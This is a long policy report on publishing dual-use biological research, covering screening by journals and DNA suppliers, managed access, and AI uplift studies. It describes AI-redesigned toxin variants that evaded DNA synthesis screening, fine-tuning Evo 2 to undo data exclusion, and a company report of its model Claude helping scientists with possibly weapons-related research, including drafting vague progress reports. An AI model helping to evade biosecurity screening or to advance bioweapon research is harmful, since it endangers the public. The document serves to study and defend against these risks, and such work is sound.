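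ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the banned categories are too broad and that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government invested in safer laboratories and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. At the National Academies workshop, the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall blamed earlier restrictions for some of the gaps in scientists' knowledge of the H5N1 now spreading in birds and cows. A funding ban is a greater loss to science than a redaction, since nobody gets the knowledge at all.

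### How other countries differ

Countries differ mainly in whether their rules depend on who funds the research. Canada licenses laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens whether their funding is public or private, although a licence mainly concerns safety and security inside the laboratory. The US policy applies mostly through federal funding. An institution that takes federal money must also report dangerous privately funded projects, but a company with no federal money is only encouraged to follow the rules. The US government is exploring ways to cover private research too.

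The Netherlands has applied export law to a manuscript, although the courts never settled whether it was right to do so. The same EU rules apply in Germany, but its constitution protects freedom of research, and it relies heavily on ethics committees run by scientists. A researcher with colleagues in several countries may therefore face a funding rule in one, a licence requirement in another and a voluntary review in a third. None of these is likely to catch every dangerous paper, and a paper published in one country can be read in the others.

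### How journals and preprint servers screen papers now

At the 2025 workshop, Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the US advisory board, said ASM had created a committee for its journals after the H5N1 dispute. Staff flag papers that may be dual-use research of concern, and a varied group of experts discusses them. The committee has asked authors for changes but has never rejected a paper over safety or security.

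This record may mean that small changes are usually enough, or that few really dangerous papers reach ASM. It could also mean that reviewers are reluctant to reject good science over a harm they can't estimate. The workshop record doesn't include the number of papers the committee examined or the changes it requested, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Valda Vinson of *Science* said journals generally expect authors to share data and code but allow exceptions, for example to protect patients' privacy or the locations of endangered species. Editors handle biosecurity exceptions case by case and usually consult several experts about borderline papers. Vinson said journals "don't really have a good general solution".

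Preprint servers publish papers before peer review, so they have less time and fewer reviewers than journals. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said that bioRxiv and medRxiv, two of the main servers for biology and medicine, check submissions for dangerous material and pass doubtful ones to higher levels of review. He wanted more resources and a clearer process for deciding what should worry the screeners. Dryad, which stores research data, has people check every submission for sensitive material. If it declines to publish something, it refers the authors to repositories that control access.

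Computational work is harder to screen because the model, dataset or software may be more hazardous than the paper, and a scientist can release it on another website where no journal editor will see it. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that partial release would work for some tools, such as a system that designs biological molecules, because people either have access or they don't. Data are easier to release in part, and in 2025 a Microsoft-led team placed the most sensitive material from its study of DNA screening under managed access.

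### Is publication too late a point for control?

Imperiale told the workshop that "the publication stage is way too late in the process". By the time a journal receives a paper, the experiment is finished, the dangerous organism may exist, and the laboratory's staff know how they made it. They may also have talked about the work, as Fouchier did before the advisory board considered the H5N1 paper. Authors who disagree with one journal's decision can submit to another.

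Journal reviewers are also poorly placed to judge these papers. Imperiale said that most of them don't really know what the security concerns are. Scientists often don't either. Imperiale had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, before joining the advisory board.

Many at the workshop therefore wanted the assessment to begin when scientists plan or seek funding for a project. Lewis and colleagues agree that it is better to plan for a hazard before the experiment than to argue about it when the paper is ready. At that stage, a funder can ask for a safer experiment, and the researchers can decide who will see the results.

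But the participants disagreed about who should do this. Brase doubted that government funders have the expertise, and Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds biology research, thought the people building a system usually understand it best. Those people are also optimistic about their own work, and their careers depend on it. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad did not think researchers should have to design and run a controlled-access system on top of their research.

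Early review also misses unexpected results. The mousepox team was trying to control mice, and a funder who read its proposal might have seen nothing to worry about. The 2026 US policy partly addresses this by requiring scientists to stop if a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous and to report it within 24 hours. That might prevent further experiments, but the scientists would already know the result, and someone would still have to decide how much of it to publish.

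## How are AI-designed biological threats shared with defenders?

In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, reported that the same software could also look for poisons. The software normally avoids toxic molecules, but the scientists made it favour them for a talk at a Swiss conference on new threats from chemistry and biology. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 candidates, including some known nerve agents. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) explains the general idea but withholds the new molecules, and the scientists did not make any of them.

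Some chemists thought the danger was smaller than it sounded, because the toxicity scores were only predictions and anyone able to make a nerve agent could choose a known one. If they were right, the withheld list would have given an attacker little uplift. The bigger risk was probably the attention hazard, since news reports introduced the idea to people who had never considered it. Withholding the list did not reduce that risk. The researchers also had nobody to warn privately, because no single organisation could stop chemists from adapting similar software. They suggested that developers offer such models through a hosted service and release code and data only on request.

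A year later, a team led by Microsoft found a related problem in biology. This time, a few dozen companies could act on a private warning.

### A flaw in DNA screening

Scientists who design a protein on a computer usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in ten countries, sets standards for checking these orders. Its members check who the customer is and use software to compare the order with known toxins and pathogens. Tessa Alexanian of the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) said on Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas* (2025) that this checkpoint is so useful because a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

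In autumn 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether freely available AI tools could redesign a harmful protein so that DNA companies' screening software no longer recognised it. Working only on a computer, they generated thousands of variants of one well-known toxin. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their software, which missed them.

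Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team consulted the company's security staff and adopted the procedure that computer emergency response teams use for software flaws. The team told a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity officials at the White House, and brought in the makers of four screening tools. Jake Beal, who works for one of these makers, thought the group should include anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, because he saw no point in shutting out people who could already do it.

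The tool makers made a first fix within about two weeks, but it covered only one toxin. The team then extended the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. Around July 2024, after about ten months of confidential work, the team told the consortium's members about the flaw and where they could get the updated software. It posted a cautious version of the paper that December, and *Science* published the full version in October 2025.

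Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the repairs greatly improved detection. Before the repairs, the screening tools varied widely, and some flagged hardly any of the variants most likely to keep their original function. Afterwards, the tools caught about 97% of those variants on average.

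Nobody knows how many of the variants would work, because the team judged them by their predicted shapes. Testing them in a laboratory would have meant making toxins. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that the AI tools it tested may not be good enough to design proteins that both work and evade detection by the repaired software. The original flaw may therefore have been less dangerous than it seemed from the detection figures.

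In July 2026, much of the same team published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether the repaired tools could recognise short pieces of the redesigned proteins. Two of the four did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But the sample included only variants that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length, so the results don't show how well the tools recognise pieces of the variants they had missed.

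These repairs will probably become less effective over time. The software still looks for similarity to known proteins, and future AI tools may design working proteins that resemble nothing in nature. Wittmann and colleagues want software that predicts what a protein does, but no such system is ready for use. *Beyond sequence similarity* also argues for this approach and proposes starting with toxins because their effects are the easiest to predict. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, would like the Microsoft test repeated every six months.

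### Who can see the details

Repairing the software took much less time than deciding what to publish, which Wittmann recalled taking between a year and a half and nearly two years. The team's advisers disagreed, and the peer reviewers at *Science* asked for details the team had left out. The team settled on a managed-access scheme run by IBBIS.

The team considered how much each piece of information would further help someone who already had the open-source tools. It concluded that it could publish much of what it had left out of the 2024 version. It restricted three kinds of material, listed here from least to most hazardous: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code that produced the sequences.

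Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before they receive anything. Alexanian said that most people with a reason to see the data should be able to get it. Scientists without an institution can explain why they don't have one, and the committee gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply.

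Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. IBBIS can also declassify material once the risk subsides. Horvitz's description includes no date or test for that decision, so material could stay restricted permanently because nobody reviews it.

Microsoft's descriptions of the scheme date from its launch and give no figures for applications, approvals or refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee grants access as generously as Alexanian intended. The team was still using the scheme in July 2026, when it added the data from its follow-up study.

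Giving the material to IBBIS, a non-profit, reduces the conflict of interest that arose in the botulinum case. However, IBBIS is not entirely independent, because Alexanian is an author of the paper and Microsoft funds the scheme.

Managed access also costs money. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, interviewed a small international organisation whose description closely matches IBBIS. The organisation expected to spend staff time checking every applicant, and possibly to pay lawyers to write the agreements and deal with export controls. Few university laboratories could afford this for a single paper.

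### How screening flaws differ from software flaws

Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi point out in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that screening flaws, unlike most software flaws, tend to affect many tools at once. They often arise because biologists have learned something new, or because the public databases the tools depend on are inconsistent. A researcher who notifies only one tool maker may leave the others exposed when the work is published.

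The repair is also less clear-cut, because a screening company has to judge how much an order can differ from a known toxin before the software ignores it. If the software is too strict, it flags harmless orders. In the 2026 follow-up, one of the four tools had a high rate of false alarms, which its maker reduced in a newer version.

Beal and Alexanian belong to the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of the sequences that screening should catch. Its members have coordinated responses to the Microsoft study and to another led by Ben-Gurion University. They have agreements for sharing sensitive data and are setting up a permanent working group to connect the people who test screening tools with the people who maintain them. The Microsoft team had to find these contacts itself, partly by approaching chief executives. With a permanent group, the next team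 to find a weakness could warn the tools' maintainers immediately.

The working group can't make every DNA company install a fix. Diggans told the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) that screening follows voluntary guidance. Publication adds the most risk at companies that screen with outdated software, because an attacker doesn't need the research to get past a company that doesn't screen at all.

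### Two proposals for data and models

The IBBIS scheme protects the results of one study. Two proposals from 2026 would apply managed access much more widely, and before anyone has found a particular flaw.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for new data about pathogens, based on what an AI model could learn from the data. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and level 4 covers data on what makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms. To use data at the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computer system called a "trusted research environment". The data would stay inside, and scientists would receive only results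 that had passed a check.

Carter and Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Developers can release tools at the lowest level to everyone. The checks on who can use a tool become stricter at each higher level, from an institutional email address, to a video call or identity document, to proof of a specific project, such as a grant.

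The NTI framework also distinguishes between downloading a model and using it through a hosted service. Someone with a copy can remove its safeguards, retrain it or pass it on, whereas a host can watch for suspicious requests and cut off access. Hosted use therefore requires only the checks that apply to downloads one level lower. For example, anyone could use a level 2 tool through a host, but only identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation could download it.

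| | Biosecurity Data Levels | NTI framework |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | New data about pathogens | AI tools for biology |
| Who sets the level | The scientists, before they collect data, and then a review committee | The developer, ideally with help from biosecurity experts |
| Who has to comply | All scientists, whether their funding is public or private | Developers and hosts that choose to |
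| Who runs it | An independent board that the US Congress would create | Developers themselves, or platforms that host many tools |
| Appeals | To a neutral body, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions | No formal route, but hosts should publish clear criteria |

The proposals complement each other. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described a biological AI tool as a condensed form of its training data, so restricting the tool achieves little if anyone can download the data and train another. The NTI framework is easier to start because developers can adopt it without waiting for legislation. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is already building managed access into its AI platform. But the framework is voluntary, so developers can ignore it.

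### Does leaving out dangerous data work?

Some developers have tried to make their models safer by leaving viral data out of training. EvolutionaryScale excluded millions of viral sequences from ESM3, a model of proteins, and the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Both models did worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses, which suggests that leaving out the data limited their abilities.

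This protection is easy to undo if the model and the data are both public. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which James Black and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the data proposal, trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses that it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users had done something similar with the first Evo model.

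These experiments measured predictions, and a model that predicts well may still be unable to design a working virus. But the experiments show that a developer can't rely only on excluding data from training. Excluding data works better if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls any further training, or if the excluded data is hard to obtain.

Bloomfield and colleagues use the same evidence to argue for controlling data at its source. Their proposal would not have prevented the retraining of Evo 2, because the sequences were already public and the levels apply only to new data. It would do more to control data from experiments that measure how particular changes affect a virus, since these are expensive and many have not been done yet. The proposal assumes that dangerous models need such measurements, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already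 predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If those models improve enough, public data may be enough to build a dangerous model, and the levels will need revision.

Excluding data also harms legitimate research. At the National Academies workshop, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale said that leaving out data had made ESM3 less useful to scientists who study viruses or develop vaccines. Managed access could give those scientists a complete version while the public version stays limited.

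### Would controls slow the response to an outbreak?

In early 2020, scientists benefited from immediately sharing data on the COVID-19 virus. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, notes that the first genome went online on 10 January. Companies were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research, including studies of how mutations affected the virus's entry into cells, might have fallen into the top two data levels. Even the genome would probably have been level 1, which requires managed access.

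Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The blog post supports that exception but argues that a committee probably could not apply it in time, since in January 2020 nobody knew how far COVID-19 would spread. The restrictions could instead lift automatically when health authorities report a new virus in people, and a committee could restore them for later data if the outbreak turns out to be small. Data published in the meantime would stay public, but a few unnecessary releases may be acceptable if the rule speeds up vaccine development.

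### Unequal access and leaks

Checks on identity and affiliation favour scientists at famous, wealthy institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried most about the effect on researchers in poorer countries and at new organisations, who may have good reasons to seek access but few of the usual credentials. As in the H5N1 dispute, these checks could also weaken defences by shutting out the laboratories that are first to encounter a new virus.

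Carter and Butchello recommend that platforms accept several kinds of evidence, and one of their interviewees wanted a person, not an automated check, to make the decision. They also argue that a hosted service can widen access, because users don't need powerful computers or much technical skill. Such a service works well for people who only want to run a model, but it helps less if they need to inspect or rebuild it, or if they distrust the host. Some scientists outside the United States might avoid a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee said that others might hide their research interests for fear of losing funding. Approval can also be slow. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, so their own proposal includes deadlines and appeals.

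Any approved user could also leak the material, and as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* notes, nobody could recall it. The agreements that IBBIS uses may deter honest scientists from sharing files carelessly but won't stop a determined thief. A trusted research environment gives better protection because the user never receives the file, but it costs more, particularly if scientists need to train large models inside it. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one. They also suggest hidden markers to help trace leaks, but concede that current markers may not survive editing or laboratory work.

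A leak from the IBBIS scheme would probably do limited damage. Someone with enough skill could rebuild the Microsoft team's system from open-source tools, and the record of which sequences escaped detection is useful mainly against companies that have not updated their software. A leak of new measurements showing how to make a virus more contagious would be much worse, because no software update could protect people from the virus.

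## Have attackers or defenders made use of published weapons research?

Both attackers and defenders have used published weapons research, though the evidence is thin. Al-Qaeda's leaders read published work on biological weapons before trying and failing to make one. On the defensive side, a detailed public warning led an international ethics committee to call for a halt to one hazardous line of biological research. Researchers who study software flaws can count attacks before and after disclosure, but biological attacks are too rare for that. The evidence consists mainly of a message from one attacker, interviews with members of a cult, an AI company's records of its users, and experiments with volunteers. Only the message directly links an attacker's interest in a weapon to public warnings about it.

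### Al-Qaeda and the sugar bag

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, about a book on chemical and biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying that people could make them easily from available materials. A journalist later found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy, quotes it at length.

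This is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague. But it doesn't explain why al-Qaeda wanted weapons of mass destruction. Bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty the year before, and the group had had a committee for such weapons since the early 1990s. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to this longstanding ambition. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* draws on a manuscript by a purported member of al-Qaeda's ruling council, who recalled that the leaders first wanted a deterrent against the United States and looked for nuclear weapons first. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

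These accounts are compatible with Zawahiri's. A group that already wanted a terrible weapon may have overlooked germs until its enemies described them as cheap and simple. The warnings probably had less influence on whether al-Qaeda pursued such a weapon than on which one it pursued and how easy its leaders expected the work to be.

One of those warnings may have come from the US defence secretary, William Cohen. In November 1997 he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Searchers allegedly found a photograph of this in Afghanistan. If Cohen's appearance did catch al-Qaeda's attention, redacting scientific papers would not have prevented that, since his warning contained no technical detail.

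The book led Zawahiri to articles in *Science* and two medical journals, and to several other books, which he asked Atif to find. But he had already concluded that hiring a specialist would be "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". The programme began the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

The first specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist, travelled to Europe but failed to obtain either a dangerous strain of anthrax or a vaccine. He complained about the lack of money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, a former army medical officer with a bachelor's degree, worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the US-led invasion in October 2001. Published work had given al-Qaeda a reading list, but the group still lacked a dangerous strain and enough people who knew how to work with one. Nobody knows how far the second attempt would have got without the invasion, and a US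 commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first thought.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo attack, had about 10,000 members in Japan and far more money than al-Qaeda's programme. Between 1990 and 1993 it tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax. The evidence that it relied on published research is much weaker than the evidence that al-Qaeda did.

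Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, whose team interviewed cult members in prison. The cult had a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, and two members said they had planned to make it lethal through "genetic engineering". Danzig's team speculated that they meant a method that Russian scientists published in 1989. There is no concrete evidence that the cult had all the materials the method required. The head of the cult's biological work could also have heard about the method without reading the paper, because scientists at the university where he had studied were developing it at around that time. Bleek thinks the method was almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities.

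Aum also failed at much simpler tasks. It made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult's sprayers worked badly too.

The cult's chemists did better than its biologists. They made the nerve agent sarin, which the cult used in attacks that killed 20 people in 1994 and 1995, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig's explanation was that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". If so, written instructions help a chemical attacker more than a biological one, and researchers have a stronger reason to leave out the working steps when they describe a chemical pathway.

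Lack of skill was not Aum's only obstacle. Its leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please its founder, Shoko Asahara. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* argues that a paranoid atmosphere full of fantasy is bad for scientific judgement. A calmer group might have got more out of the same literature.

After repeated failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The same warnings encouraged Zawahiri, who had not yet tried to make such a weapon. This fits one biosecurity expert's view that sober accounts put attackers off. Al-Qaeda's leaders had heard that the weapons were simple to make. A warning that also described the difficulties might have interested them less, though two cases are too few to be sure.

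### Mirror life: a warning published years ahead

Defenders repaired DNA-screening software after a private warning, so that episode provides little evidence about the value of publication. The warning about mirror life is a better example because it was public from the start.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science* called "Confronting risks of mirror life", along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems might fail to recognise it, and that the viruses and other predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria could not attack it. They thought nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade.

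They saw this delay as a chance to prevent the danger and invited other researchers to look for mistakes in their analysis. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed it was safe, and that funders not support attempts. They did not want to stop work on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which could become useful medicines.

Shevlane and Dafoe's considerations also favoured openness here. The people most likely to make a mirror bacterium were well-meaning scientists such as Kate Adamala, the article's first author, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up. Nobody could have privately contacted every scientist and funder who might start a similar project. Attackers gained little in the short term, because no working method existed for the report to disclose or withhold. The long-term risk is harder to judge. The report discusses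 how feasible mirror bacteria are as well as how dangerous, and, like the smallpox genome, it will still be public when the technology has improved.

In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. Scientists held a series of meetings on the subject and disagreed about how much of the preparatory research to restrict. These responses are easy to trace to the warning, but the recommendation is not binding, and no one can know whether somebody would have made the bacteria without the warning.

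### Five scientists and their chatbot

AI companies can see a person's requests as that person works, evidence that historians of terrorism rarely have. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its model Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents them as the first public evidence of this kind from any private company.

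| Research | What Claude did | Clues to where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more harmful | Its safeguards blocked the original grant application, but it later helped edit research documents | None |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Older, weaker versions helped plan experiments and analyse data | The scientist drew on Claude's knowledge of the literature |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Claude drafted the central hypothesis |
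| Designing molecules based on venoms | Helped build a catalogue and a design system | The researchers cited articles on the dual-use nature of protein design |
| Redesigning toxins | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports | The work belonged to a national research programme |

The evidence is slight. The venom researchers had evidently read about the dangers of protein design, but they may have cited those articles only to acknowledge the risks of their own work. In the smallpox case, part of the idea may have come from the model. The bird flu scientist could have read the papers by Fouchier and Kawaoka, which had been public for fourteen years, but Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened. A professional virologist could also easily become interested in how viruses spread without a public warning.

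The way Anthropic chose the cases makes them even less informative about attention hazards. It reported people who hid their purpose well or had a plausible scientific reason for their requests, because it expects its safeguards to stop most users who openly say they want to cause harm. But an untrained person who gets the idea of a biological attack from a news story is more likely to state that aim openly. Anthropic may have records of such people, but none is among the five cases.

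Anthropic does not accuse the five scientists of intending harm. It withheld their countries, institutions and techniques, partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking its suspicions. Gregory Koblentz, a critic of the horsepox paper, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the published details whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to see the scientists' publications, funding and the affiliations of their institutions. All five had used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, which might suggest secrecy, or only that they wanted the best available tool.

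Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't see the cases as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat, and it judged that Claude had given the bird flu scientist only limited uplift.

Defenders have used what Anthropic found, though not always with lasting effect. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic warned governments and other AI companies and helped take down the network that gave the scientists access. The operator was back within days, and changed the service to send sensitive biology questions to models with weaker safeguards.

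### Measuring help from models

Experiments can measure uplift more precisely than case records can. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, all on a computer, and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

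Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, switching between the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and programming experience but little background in biology, were each assigned to one condition and typically did one coding task. The models were from 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

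Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer between the two groups. On three of the four tests that experts also took, novices with models did better than the experts, who had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes a question. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the novices scored 25% and the experts 33%. The best model working alone scored 49%, so the novices did not get all the help the models could have given.

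The largest weakness is the small number of participants. The same ten people gave most of the written answers, and they knew which condition they were in. Almost 90% of participants with models did not indicate that safeguards had been difficult to overcome, but some may have met refusals and not mentioned them. Because the tasks were all digital, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the advantage would carry over to a laboratory.

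The researchers acknowledge that their paper is an attention hazard, because it tells readers that a model can make up for some of the missing expertise that used to hold novices back. They published it anyway, arguing that concealing the evidence would leave governments and developers unable to prepare. They reported combined results and left out anything a reader could use as instructions. This removes the data hazard, but the headline result is still an attention hazard. By 2026, however, newspapers had already covered the possibility widely, so the paper probably gave few attackers a new idea.

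### Why these studies don't measure help from papers

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as what a model adds to the documents, search engines and software that people already have. They calculate it by dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people without it. Both groups can read published papers, so this ratio can't measure how much the papers help.

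A new paper could even make a model look safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone and 40% can with the internet and a model. The uplift ratio is 4. Someone then publishes a clear account of the hardest step, and the figures rise to 30% and 45%. The ratio falls to 1.5, so someone who measured only the ratio would conclude that the model had become safer, even though more people in both groups can now complete the task.

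One task in the novice study may show this effect. For a long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main published paper on the subject. Participants without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspect that the paper had already provided much of what a model would have added. But the comparison is unreliable because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. The study also didn't measure the paper's effect, since no group attempted the task without it.

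A better experiment would give each of four groups of volunteers the paper, the model, both or neither. It could use a harmless task of similar difficulty, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for uplift studies. The results would help authors judge whether removing a section from a paper makes any difference to people who can ask a model instead.

### When the reader is a model

Someone can also benefit from a paper they have never seen by using a model trained on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested a way to prevent this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). For some of the models, they first used automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data.

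The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining far better than models whose developers had added safeguards only after the initial training, when the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. This result is more encouraging than the retraining of the genome model Evo 2, but the two experiments tested different kinds of model on different tasks, so they don't directly conflict.

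Filtering did not stop the model from using the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Many models can now search the web, so removing a paper from the training data achieves little if the model can find it online. The models in the experiment were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Leaving a hazardous detail out of a paper keeps it from human readers, future training data and web searches. Once published, it stays out of models only if every developer filters it from their training data and nobody gives it to a model later.

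### Does a lack of hands-on skill still protect us?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, such as recognising by eye that a culture has gone wrong. If making biological weapons requires such knowledge, publishing a method adds less risk, because most readers could not carry it out.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that such intangible factors held back small programmes, including Aum's, as much as large state ones. Secrecy makes the problem worse by limiting how knowledge spreads, even among a programme's own staff. Al-Qaeda's experience fits this account. Its leaders had the literature, but the scientists they approached lacked materials or money, or refused to help.

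Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit whose staff also took part in the novice study. Expert judgement, such as diagnosing a failure that no manual describes, can take years to acquire, but they estimate that people can learn basic laboratory skills in days with supervision or weeks without it. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that some teenagers have taught themselves to edit bacteria at home.

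The disagreement is mainly about which skills an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues believe the simplest route to harm requires only basic skills. If they are right, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of ambitious weapons programmes is a poor guide to what a less ambitious attacker could do. But nobody can publicly demonstrate that basic skills are enough without describing the route, so most readers have to take the claim on trust. The number of biology graduates is also weak evidence about untrained people working alone, since graduates had teachers and did not have to hide their work.

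Aum's record supports both sides. The cult let other microbes contaminate its cultures, a problem that Jia and colleagues think a beginner can learn to spot within weeks or months. Yet Aum had a trained virologist, a doctor and millions of dollars, and did not solve the problem in three years. Bleek blames careless work at least as much as the inherent difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept.

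AI could reduce the obstacle by answering questions as they arise, which a paper can't do. On a written test of practical virology problems, novices using models scored 28%, while experts scored 22%. But a model can more easily describe how to hold a pipette than detect that someone is holding it badly. For now, an author can reasonably count on a lack of expert judgement to prevent misuse of a difficult method, but should not count on a lack of basic skills to prevent misuse of an easy one.

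### What the record leaves out

The surviving evidence about attackers depends partly on luck. Zawahiri's message is public because a journalist happened to buy the computer it was stored on. Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum's chemical weapons, which had killed people, and apparently nobody questioned the leading members in detail about the biological ones until Danzig's team did so years later. Governments may know of other plots that drew on published research and have kept them secret. Attackers who read a paper and gave up leave even less evidence.

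By contrast, exaggerated reports would inflate any count of biological plots that relied on published accounts without checking them. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* examines every allegation about the cult's biological work and concludes that each effort failed or never took place. It also traces how the false stories passed from one account to the next.

Forecasts have also been unreliable. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear materials within five or ten years. Some of them published surveys of expert opinion. No attack on the scale they feared followed. The warnings may have been wrong, or they may have led governments to take precautions that worked.

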